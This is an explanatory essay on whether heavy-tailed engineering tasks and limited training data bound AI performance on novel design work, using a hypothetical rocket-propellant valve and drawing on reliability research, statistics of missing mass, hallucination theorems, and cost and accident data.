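# Do heavy-tailed tasks and the limits of training data bound what AI can do in novel engineering?

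## The argument and its premises

Current AI systems learn from examples, and some critics argue that this limits what they can do in engineering, where many problems have few or no precedents. One example is a valve for a rocket engine that burns a propellant nobody has used before. The valve has to open within milliseconds, hold back high-pressure liquid when shut, and survive vibration and extreme temperatures. Engineers know a great deal about doing this with kerosene, liquid oxygen, hydrogen and methane, but they may know little more about the new propellant than its basic chemistry. Somebody still has to find out whether it attacks the usual seal materials, leaves deposits inside the valve or decomposes under sudden pressure.

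### Learning from examples

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next word. The program compares this output with the word that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model further on tasks such as programming problems, where a program can check the result and reward success. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model's response to a new request depends on the parameters, the text of the request, and anything the system looks up or computes along the way.

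The training distribution is the range of cases a model learned from and how often each kind occurred. Each example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, so common cases shape it far more than rare ones. For valves, the training text might include thousands of pages on kerosene and oxygen systems, a few dozen on propellants that reached a test stand but never flew, and nothing on the new propellant. A case is out of distribution when it appears rarely or never in the training data.

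An engineering task is novel when its requirements, operating conditions or working principle have no close precedent. The valve is novel in its operating conditions. It would be novel in its requirements if it had to weigh a tenth as much as current valves of its kind, and in its working principle if it had to stop the flow without moving parts. As is usual with novel tasks, most of the design will still be routine, including the threads, flanges, springs and wall thickness.

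Capability is what a system can achieve at least sometimes, and reliability is how often it succeeds. A model that produces one sound valve design in twenty attempts has the capability but is unreliable. Whether that is good enough depends on who or what picks the sound design out of the twenty.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability more finely, along lines they took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They ask whether a system behaves alike on repeated runs (consistency), whether it withstands changes in conditions (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its results (predictability) and how bad its failures are (safety). Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how much an average success rate can hide. If a system succeeds on a task in a share p of repeated runs, that task scores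 (2p − 1)², and they average the scores over all tasks. Take two systems that each succeed half the time overall. One gets kerosene valves right on every run and valves for the new propellant on none, so p is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other succeeds at random on everything, so p is 0.5 throughout and its consistency is 0. An engineer can use the consistent system safely by keeping it to kerosene, while the erratic one needs checking everywhere. (A system that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is not the same thing as reliability in the plain sense of how often a system succeeds.)

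Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of releases had brought clear gains in capability but only small gains in reliability. They tested robustness with mild disturbances: a reworded instruction, a changed date format, or a tool that timed out. Their result is good evidence that, on ordinary work, capability can improve without a matching gain in reliability. The study did not measure either property on work like the valve.

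### The argument in four steps

The argument against AI in novel engineering runs as follows.

1. Engineering work has heavy tails: rare cases stay significant in total, however many common ones somebody has already dealt with.
2. Learned systems are unreliable outside their training distribution.
3. Neither more data nor anything a system does during the task, such as reasoning, searching through designs, simulating or experimenting, closes that gap.
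4. Superhuman engineering, meaning engineering better than the best human engineers can do, needs reliability in that gap.

Therefore, the capability of AI in novel engineering is bounded.

Each premise rules out a different way to avoid the conclusion. Without premise 1, the gap might exist, but engineers would seldom run into cases like the valve. The computer scientist Hector Levesque argued earlier from long tails of this kind. Premise 3 addresses the obvious remedies. For the valve, these are to add whatever data exist on the propellant, let the model reason from the chemistry, simulate a thousand designs, or soak some seals in the liquid and inspect them a week later. If any of these works well enough, the gap adds expense and delay but is not a bound. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. An unreliable designer could still outdo people if it proposed a hundred valves overnight and tests identified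 the best one, so the argument has to explain why that would not count or would not work.

The claim that AI is "bounded" also needs a standard of comparison. Human engineers have limits too, and the unfamiliar propellant is also unfamiliar to them. The conclusion matters only if the bound on AI is below, at, or not far above the level people reach.

### How strong the conclusion is

On the boldest reading, AI cannot do novel engineering at all. Premise 2 as written does not support this, since an unreliable system still succeeds sometimes. The premise would have to be that learned systems never get such cases right, or do so too rarely for anyone to find the successes. Premise 3 also has to hold in full, because search combined with a good test can make rare successes usable. Premise 4 is almost unnecessary, because the required success rate is irrelevant if no attempt ever yields a working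 valve. Premise 1 can be quite weak, because a single unfamiliar problem that the design cannot avoid, such as the seal, is enough to make the whole valve fail.

A more moderate reading is that AI cannot do such work reliably. The four premises support this reading as they stand, and all four are needed. Premise 1 determines how often unfamiliar cases come up, and therefore how much a weakness in handling them reduces reliability. Premise 4 has to specify how often the design must be right, and whether that standard applies to the model alone or to the model together with its simulators, its test stand and the people who review the drawings.

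On the most modest reading, AI cannot do such work on the first attempt without experiments. This reading keeps premises 1 and 2 but weakens premise 3 considerably, to the claim that existing data and reasoning leave the gap open. Experiments may close it. Premise 4 becomes the claim that some important engineering has to work the first time, or that the trials are too slow, costly or dangerous to run. Where trials are cheap, the conclusion can be true but have little practical effect. It may also be true of people, who test their valves too. It is disputed how far a very capable system could do without such trials.

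Refuting one of these readings does not necessarily refute the others. One working valve from an AI system would refute the claim that AI cannot do the work at all, but it would not settle the claim about reliability. If the valve came after fifty test firings, it would not refute the claim about first attempts either.

### Who argues for it

This form of the argument combines premises from its best-known proponents, each of whom supplies some of them. They write more often about AI in general or about software than about hardware such as valves and engines.

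The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for premise 2 the longest. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), he called it his "training distribution argument" and dated it to 1998. The argument is that neural networks generalize within the distribution of data they learned from, but their generalizations tend to break down outside it. The 1998 paper, *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, examined rules that hold for any item and argued that the networks popular at the time could not learn to extend such rules beyond the space of their training examples.

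He described one of his experiments from that time in an interview (Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*). He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks generalized to some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training never required a 1 in the last place. Given 111 (seven), a network that has learned always to put 0 there returns 110 (six). Training on more even numbers would not help, since none of them ends in 1. The experiment is a small example of the half of premise 3 that concerns data.

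By 2024 Marcus was making the point in terms of outliers, which brings it close to premise 1. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he discussed a crash in which a car's software failed to recognize an overturned double trailer. He quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has also argued that heavy tails limit what road testing can achieve. Koopman attributed the failure to a lack of training pictures of a trailer in that position, and said a person would have noticed that something big was in the road. Marcus wanted a general rule against running into big things, one that does not depend on past examples of each big thing at each angle. He called the difficulty inherent in how neural networks learn.

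Marcus's conclusion concerns the reliability of LLMs and their close relatives, and the bound might not apply to an engineer using a different kind of AI. His 2025 essay responded to a study by Apple researchers of "reasoning" models, LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. A then-current Claude model fell below 80 percent accuracy with seven discs and hardly ever managed eight, and supplying the solution procedure did not help. Marcus conceded that many people fail with eight discs too, but replied that people built computers to be reliable where they themselves are not. He also acknowledged that LLMs can write code to make up for their weaknesses, but added that even this is not dependable. He thinks other kinds of AI may do better, above all neurosymbolic systems,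 which join neural networks to explicit rules and symbols. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, published in April 2026, he described these systems as a stronger starting point with potential for better generalization. He also found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but still not to be trusted.

Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. In a 2024 article for Mind Matters, *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail*, he argued that fat tails, by which he means significant events far from the average, are "where intelligence actually happens", while an LLM is built to give the statistically expected answer. He uses two examples from medicine. In 1928 Alexander Fleming found a mold killing the bacteria in a neglected dish and, instead of throwing the dish away, inferred the cause, which led to penicillin.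 John Snow traced cholera in London to a water pump when most people blamed bad air. Larson thinks colleagues who expect a future AI to capture outliers are missing the point, which puts him nearest to the claim that AI cannot do such work at all. Yet he attributes people's advantage to their constant interaction with their surroundings, as when Fleming examined the dish, so his argument relies heavily on the part of premise 3 that concerns experiment.

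Jeremy Howard's version of the argument comes closest to engineering. He developed ULMFiT, an early method of training a language model on general text and then adapting it to a particular task, and a model now types perhaps 90 percent of his code. In a March 2026 podcast interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he said that LLMs cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution, then softened this to say that such a model can do it, "but it won't do it well". He compared an LLM to a curve fitted to points on a page, which follows the points closely but veers off wildly beyond the last of them. An LLM, on his account, does the same in far more dimensions. He conceded that the training distribution is so large, and its contents can be combined in so many ways, that nobody yet knows where the limits are.

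Howard reports from his own research that when he asks an LLM to design something people have not designed many times before, it gives him a design for something superficially similar. For the valve, this would mean a competent methane valve with the wrong seals. He explains successes the same way. Anthropic had used Claude to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, in the newer language Rust. Howard called the result a translation of compilers already in the training data. He pointed to a design choice that only Claude's compiler shares with the original, and that the original's author regards as a mistake. Scarfe objected that the system also had a large set of tests, so it could try things and keep what passed. Howard thought the result could be explained without the tests. He concluded that LLMs are bad at software engineering, as distinct from writing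 code, that this may always be so, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect otherwise.

One of his own stories shows the difference between capability and reliability in practice. A new version of IPykernel, a component of more than 5,000 lines that runs code in the Jupyter programming environment, kept crashing his company's product, and he could not find the fault. After about two weeks of going back and forth between two OpenAI models, he had a version that, as far as he can tell, is the only one that works correctly. He does not know whether to rely on it in the product, because no one understands the code or can tell which unusual condition might break it.

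### The opposing view, and an objection to the wording

These critics dispute the expectation that AI will soon match or surpass people at such work. The strongest form of this expectation, common among those who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, is that a sufficiently capable system could do engineering far beyond human ability, even building molecular machines that nobody today knows how to build. People who hold this view often cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human play at the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. They agree with the critics that a system unable to generalize far beyond its training could not build such machines, because nobody could supply a million failed attempts for it to learn from. But they expect that systems able to generalize that far will come, while the critics doubt that present methods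 will produce them.

Some programmers and researchers who discussed Howard's interview online raised a different objection, that "outside the training distribution" is too vague a phrase to support the argument. If the inside includes everything anyone has written and anything that can be made by recombining it at any level of abstraction, it is hard to name a design problem that falls outside. The valve could count as inside, because seals, propellant chemistry and fluid flow each have a large literature, or as outside, because nobody has put them together for this liquid. Blaming the distribution after a failure explains nothing unless the same idea also predicts which requests will fail. Howard's defenders answered that a vague description can still identify a real weakness.

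One participant instead attributed many of the same failures to missing information about the particular problem, which the engineer knows but never wrote down. If so, a long and careful brief on the propellant, the failed attempts and the reasons for each requirement should fix much of the valve's design. If Howard is right, the model will still produce something close to a methane valve even with that brief.

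## What a heavy tail is and how much of it a learner has seen

Premise 1 is that engineering work has heavy tails. The tail of a distribution is the part far from its typical values, and it is heavy when the probability of an extreme value shrinks slowly as the value grows. The premise can mean that a few events are enormous, or that a great many different situations each occur very rarely. These two cases create different problems for a system that learns from examples.

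### Thin, heavy and power-law tails

Let X be a quantity that varies from case to case, such as the cost of a failure, and write P(X > x) for the probability that it exceeds x. The tail is thin if this probability falls at least as fast as an exponential, meaning that P(X > x) ≤ Ce^(−λx) for some positive constants C and λ. People's heights have thin tails. The tail is heavy if no such constants exist, so that the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, where

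P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−α)

for large x. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail.

The difference is large even close to the typical values. If P(X > x) = e^(−x), the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of a value above 20 is about 1 in 485 million. If instead P(X > x) = x^(−1.5), the chances are about 1 in 32 and 1 in 89. Under this power law, doubling the size of an event always makes it about 2.8 times rarer.

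The exponent α also determines whether the distribution has a finite average. When α is above 1, events become rare faster than they become large, and the sample average approaches a fixed value as data accumulate. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

### A few enormous events

Levesque's *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a book excerpt in the magazine Nautilus, gives an example of a heavy tail in consequences. Someone wants to know the average of a trillion numbers but can only draw samples. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. The first five average 12, and all ten average 100. The average stays near 100 until, after about a thousand draws, a 1 million raises it to roughly 1,000. Numbers of that size then appear about once every thousand draws, and the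 average holds steady. After a million draws, a 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, where it stays through a billion draws.

The true average is 100,000, though by then the sampler has every ordinary reason to trust a different figure. The collection contains a thousand numbers of about 100 trillion each, one in every billion, which account for nearly the whole total. A sample of a billion has a 37 percent chance of missing all of them. Each step up in this example makes the numbers 10,000 times bigger but only 1,000 times rarer. That corresponds to α = 0.75, so the average would be infinite if the pattern never stopped.

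Levesque then asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths in one simulated year of a new technology that would end a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. Most simulated years have fewer than 100 deaths. After a billion runs the average is 10,000, which still looks like a great improvement, but the next run could raise the average to 100,000. He concludes that someone whose expertise comes entirely from sampling may never see the events that matter most. Someone who knew the process that produced the numbers would not have to wait for a huge one to appear.

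John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applies the same idea to fixing problems as they arise. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, he imagines a fire insurance company with $2.5 million in monthly revenue. It faces claims of $5 million about once a year, $25 million about once a decade, and in general around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. He puts its expected profit at minus infinity. The company then starts preventing fires. After each big one, it finds a way to stop that sort from happening again, and within a few decades it has eliminated 95 percent of them. Its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the largest fires have different causes that nobody has dealt with. Wentworth adds that the company may be worse off, because the smaller fires it eliminated had served as warnings.

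Whether this follows depends on what "around N million" means. If claims of N million *or more* occur once every N^1.5 months, then α is 1.5 and the average loss is finite. It is about $3 million a month if the rule applies to claims as small as $1 million, and the company could break even by raising its premiums by a fifth. Preventing every fire that costs less than $25 million would remove 80 percent of the expected claims, so fixing problems as they come up would work rather well. Wentworth's infinite loss requires N^(−1.5) to describe the probability density, which is the probability per dollar of claim size. In that case α is 0.5, and preventing those fires would still leave the expected loss infinite. His figures for the claims expected once a year and once a decade fit the finite version better.

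Several readers objected that real losses have a cap, because an insurer cannot pay out more than the total of its policies. One reader put the worst case at $10 billion, with every insured building burning down, and concluded that the company would be profitable. With α at 0.5 this is too optimistic, since expected claims would still be about $100 million a month, forty times revenue. But the objection does show that conclusions about the far end of the tail need evidence about losses of that size, because losses can follow a power law exactly at every recorded size and then stop at the policy limit.

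Wentworth largely accepted this. He replied that, apart from catastrophes that threaten humanity as a whole, the trouble with long tails mostly comes from many unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences.

### Very many rare kinds

This is a heavy tail in the kinds of cases that occur. It matters more for the argument about AI because a learner is at a disadvantage with any kind of case it has not seen, even if each kind does only modest damage.

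Wentworth's example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems. Early testing finds the simple faults, and the remaining ones arise from interactions among half a dozen subsystems. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, distinct places where such a fault could occur. That figure includes the same six subsystems in every order, and groups in which one subsystem appears twice. The number of distinct sets of six is 100!/(6! × 94!), or about 1.19 billion.

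The smaller figure still supports his point. Suppose that 30 percent of the car's failures come from six-way interactions and are spread evenly over all the sets of six. A team that fixed a thousand of these sets a week for ten years would have fixed 520,000, or about 0.04 percent, so the rate of six-way failures would hardly change. The example does depend on the interactions being six-way. There are only 4,950 pairs of subsystems, which the same team could fix in five weeks, and 161,700 sets of three, which would take about three years.

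One reader objected that such failures are numerous but not necessarily likely. He thought the failures of actual cars at the time were simpler, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Another reader thought that products often become valuable at a threshold of reliability, so that hardly anyone wants one that fails once in a thousand uses but nearly everyone wants one that fails once in a hundred thousand. Ordinary testing can get a product to that threshold in some fields but not in others. Wentworth agreed that this was a better way to put it. He had already conceded that the big technology companies earn a lot from software full of bugs, since few of those bugs kill anyone.

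The two sorts of tail can also coincide. Wentworth recalls that in 2012 somebody at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a test program that generated random orders to the real market. The mistake took about 45 minutes to fix and ruined the company.

### The probability that the next case is new

For a heavy-tailed distribution over kinds of cases, statisticians measure how much a learner has not seen by the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind the learner has never seen.

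Suppose that each case belongs to one of many kinds, that kind k comes up with probability p_k, and that cases arrive independently. The chance that one case is not of kind k is 1 − p_k, so the chance that none of the first n cases is of kind k is (1 − p_k)^n. The next case then belongs to kind k with probability p_k. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the next case is the first of kind k, and adding over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

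M(n) = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n

Very common kinds add almost nothing to this sum, because n cases will almost certainly include them. A single extremely rare kind also adds little, because it is unlikely to come next. Most of the sum comes from kinds with a probability of around 1/n, each of which has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the n cases.

If there are only 100 kinds of case, all equally likely, the missing mass after n cases is 0.99^n. That is 37 percent after 100 cases and about 0.7 percent after 500. Someone whose work looked like this could eventually see every kind of case just by waiting.

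In practice nobody knows the probabilities, but the data give a good estimate of the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. If a valve manufacturer's log holds 2,000 faults and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 300/2,000, or 15 percent. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how geneticists now use the missing mass to help decide how many more genomes to sequence.

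The estimate works because each of those 300 faults would have been new if it had happened last. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n cases is Σ np_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1), the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases, which is nearly the same as after n cases when n is large.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage of its true size for every distribution. The Good-Turing estimate fails in this sense when the probabilities fall off geometrically, each a fixed fraction of the one before, but it succeeds for heavy tails that roughly follow a power law, so the limitation is harmless here.

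### How slowly more data helps

Now rank the kinds from most to least common, and suppose that the kind of rank k has probability p_k = ck^(−a), with a above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to 1. (This a describes how probability falls with rank, so it is not the α used above for the size of events.) After n cases the learner has probably seen the kinds with probability above 1/n and missed most of the others. The boundary lies at the rank K where cK^(−a) = 1/n, which gives K = (cn)^(1/a). The total probability beyond that rank is roughly

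c ∫ k^(−a) dk, from K upwards, = cK^(1−a)/(a − 1)

Substituting for K shows that the missing mass falls in proportion to n^(−(1−1/a)). Halving it therefore takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data.

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same rate for the error of a learning program. The program stores the correct answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others, so its error rate is exactly the missing mass. The table below uses his formula, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1.

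| How probability falls with rank | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Missing mass after 10,000 cases | After 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 4 times as much | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| a = 1.5 | 8 times as much | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| a = 1.1 | 2,048 times as much | 48% | 32% |

At a = 1.1, even a trillion cases leave about 9 percent of the probability on kinds the learner has never seen. By contrast, if the probabilities fell exponentially with rank, doubling the data would halve the missing mass. The strength of the argument about AI therefore depends heavily on the value of a, and "engineering has a heavy tail" is too vague until somebody measures that value.

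This result is the clearest mathematical case for the data half of premise 3. When a is near 1, collecting more examples is an almost hopeless way to cover the rare kinds. But the result applies only to learners that can't use what they learn about one kind to handle another, and Hutter deliberately made his table such a learner. He calls it "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and notes that learning to handle inputs similar to past ones is central to nearly all interesting machine learning.

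Structure shared between cases can change the rate at which a learner improves. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained neural networks on artificial sequences built in layers, with each symbol expanding into a group of simpler symbols. Some expansion rules were much rarer than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. When the network had to name the category from which the whole sequence was generated, its error eventually fell at Hutter's rate. When it had to predict the last symbol from the earlier ones, which is closer to what an LLM does, the layered structure determined how fast it improved overall, and the rare rules affected only the details of the curve.

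### What memorizing a rare case is worth

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked what a learner should do with a kind of case it has seen only once. Feldman used the long tail to explain why neural networks that classify images often fit their training examples almost perfectly, including strange and even mislabeled ones. Older theory suggested that a good learner should ignore such examples and keep to the broad patterns.

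In Feldman's model, a category like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed from different angles. The learner does not know in advance how common each one is. After n examples, some subpopulations have appeared exactly once. A few of these are outliers too rare to matter again. Others each make up around 1/n of all cases, and the learner will meet them again. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, and in a long-tailed distribution the useful ones together account for too many cases to ignore, so it has to memorize both.

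He defines a model as having memorized an example's label if it tends to get the label right when trained with that example but not when trained without it. His main theorem is that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of one-of-a-kind training examples it gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind given that it has appeared once. For 50,000 kinds whose frequency is proportional to 1/rank, and n = 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. In a problem with ten classes, the best possible error is about 15 percent, and a learner that fits none of these examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

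Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image collections. Removing the memorized examples from training noticeably reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs in which one unusual training picture allowed the model to recognize one similar unusual picture in the test.

Feldman's work partly supports the argument about AI and partly weakens it. He assumes that for many subpopulations the learner cannot predict the answer well before seeing an example, which is close to premise 2. But a single example can then be enough for the whole subpopulation, so a model that read one old report on an obscure propellant might have gained something usable from it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also suggests that memorized rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning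 via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical data.

### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

The missing mass also appears in a theory of why language models make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers statements such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and why. Almost nobody could work out from other statements whether such a statement is true. The paper calls a plausible but false statement of this sort a hallucination when a model generates it.

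Their result concerns models that are calibrated, meaning roughly that the statements a model generates with a given probability also occur in real text with that probability on average. The basic training of an LLM rewards this. Suppose that 20 percent of the true statements in the world's text are ones the training data missed. A calibrated model has to give about 20 percent of its output to statements it has not seen, and it has no means of telling the true ones from the false. Because false ones are vastly more numerous, nearly all of that 20 percent will be false. With probability of at least 99 percent, and on the assumption that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

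hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small corrections.

The Good-Turing estimate is the share of facts seen exactly once. One correction is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the other is small when there is a lot of data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their theorem treats facts as arbitrary when the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of the answers to the others. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The theorem subtracts corrections from this lower bound, and they can be large when data are scarce. With a million training examples they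 come to about 12 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed minimum error from 20 percent to about 8.

This has some experimental support. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. They also reduced it by deliberately making the model less well calibrated. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

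These theorems are much narrower than a proof that AI must fail on anything new. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, because it can learn the rule that decides them. They also see no statistical need for a model to invent book titles, since most real titles appear many times in the data. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

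Answering "I don't know" removes the bound on false statements but doesn't supply the missing knowledge, so it helps less in engineering than in conversation. A model that gives this answer when asked whether the propellant attacks a seal is safer than one that guesses, but someone still has to find a seal that works in the valve.

The most recent extension looks more threatening to AI engineering, partly because of its vocabulary. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. If the statements were engineering designs, a model could hardly propose anything new without also proposing nonsense. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are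 equally likely to be true. It also counts a statement as true only if it can occur in the source of the training data, so it would treat a sound design that this source could never contain as a hallucination.

### Are engineering cases like birthdays?

Some unseen designs are more likely to work than others, and an engineer can often tell why. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. This formula also covers cylinders in sizes nobody has made. A learner with only a table of past valve bodies would have to treat each new diameter as a new kind, but one that had extracted the formula could calculate the stress for a new diameter, so its missing mass would be irrelevant for this part of the design.

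Other facts about the valve are more like birthdays. Chemistry narrows down which seal materials might survive the new propellant, but the outcome can also depend on a trace impurity in the liquid or an additive that one supplier puts in the rubber. Nobody can derive the supplier's choice of additive from a general law. Such facts are arbitrary in very nearly the sense of the theorems, and one of them can make a design fail. But an engineer can soak the seal in the propellant and see whether it survives, and no such test exists for an unrecorded birthday.

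So most engineering tasks mix the two, and the missing mass limits a learner only on the part that cannot be worked out from shared laws. The size of that part also depends on how broadly one defines a kind, as does whether the valve counts as inside or outside the training distribution. For a given learner, two cases belong to the same kind if an example of one helps with the other, and that depends on what the learner has understood. Wentworth's count of 1.19 billion sets of subsystems shrinks in the same way if a single safeguard, such as a valve that closes whenever the power fails, makes millions of interactions harmless.

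The formula for the missing mass also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it estimates how often something new will come up in ordinary work. It does not describe projects that people choose because nobody has done them before, which are almost certain to involve something new. The missing mass does not measure what the learner can do with a new case, which is what matters for those projects.

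The mathematics is also not specific to AI. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers any procedure that learns from the same examples, and a person who has never seen somebody's birthday cannot deduce it either. If engineers worked only from a table of past cases, they would do worse than an LLM because they have seen far fewer. At a = 1.1, an engineer who had seen 10,000 cases would meet an unfamiliar kind about half the time, and the table would not help. Engineers evidently do better because they also use physical laws, analogies and tests.

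## Whether engineering work has heavy tails

Premise 1 is easiest to test with financial data, because companies and governments record what projects and accidents cost. In several of these records, costs have a heavy tail. This is evidence of a heavy tail in consequences, but a heavy tail in the kinds of task matters more for the argument about AI, and there is much less evidence for it.

### Project costs

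*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects from private firms and US government agencies. Among the 4,677 projects for which the ratio of actual to estimated cost could be calculated, the median was 1.0, so a typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio came from a workflow customization that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

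They fitted a power law to the 495 projects with ratios above 2. Their exponent of 2.3 describes the probability density, so the probability of exceeding a given ratio falls as a power law with exponent α = 1.3. On this curve, about one in eight projects that cost more than twice the estimate also cost more than ten times the estimate. The actual projects beyond that point lie above the curve, so the far tail is heavier than the fitted curve implies.

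At α = 1.3 the average overrun is finite. But α depends on where the fit begins. If it begins between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, α drops below 1 and the average becomes infinite. The paper concludes that IT projects have no finite average overrun. That conclusion is based on roughly a hundred extreme projects, while the fit with a finite average uses about five times as many.

A later paper from the same group, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had an α of 1 or less. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* gives the α as 0.92 and the sample as 11,011 projects. Only 41 percent of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects. But 18 percent of the IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, with an average overrun of 453 percent. Those overruns alone would raise the average cost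 of an IT project by about 80 percent.

Flyvbjerg's earlier study of the Olympic Games, *Regression to the Tail* (2020), put α between 1.2 and 1.7. The Games in the sample cost 2.72 times their estimates on average, but the estimate of the true average depends heavily on the choice of curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost ratio follows a bell curve, gives 2.69, while one version of the power law gives 8.46. Both curves have heavy tails, but a host city using the power law would set aside a much larger reserve.

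For IT projects, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors tested the lognormal against the power law and rejected it. In an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, the lognormal was the preferred fit for delays. Before publishing the IT fit, Flyvbjerg also disputed overrun data in general with the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui. In their reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) warned against removing outliers and mixing inconsistent baselines. Removing outliers would be especially misleading here because they make up the tail.

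### Accident losses

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. It includes any event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The damage figures cover destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, fines and other costs, plus $6 million for each death. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the paper estimates α at about 0.55. This is again a tail in consequences, and an extreme one. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents.

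The accidents before 1980 had a higher median cost, $283 million compared with $77 million for later ones, but the frequency of large losses fell exponentially with their size, so the tail was thin. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the change came from the industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Operators introduced control-room simulators for individual plants, new models for finding risks and new emergency instructions. These may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, much as Wentworth's insurance company eliminated the smaller fires. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting of small accidents would also lower the median, and 44 early accidents are a small sample for establishing that a tail is thin.

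The power law may also understate the largest accidents. The four biggest releases of radiation, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, were all far larger than the smaller releases would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that an accident can become uncontrollable once it passes a certain size. Their test used only 15 releases and barely reached statistical significance. The evidence for a separate class was weaker in dollar losses, so they kept the power law for those. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concluded more firmly that the largest accidents are outliers in both radiation released and dollar losses.

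Some nuclear experts object to fitting any such curve. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry changes its designs after each major accident, so the next accident will not come from the same source as earlier ones. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face this problem with every client who learns from past losses, and still find stable patterns.

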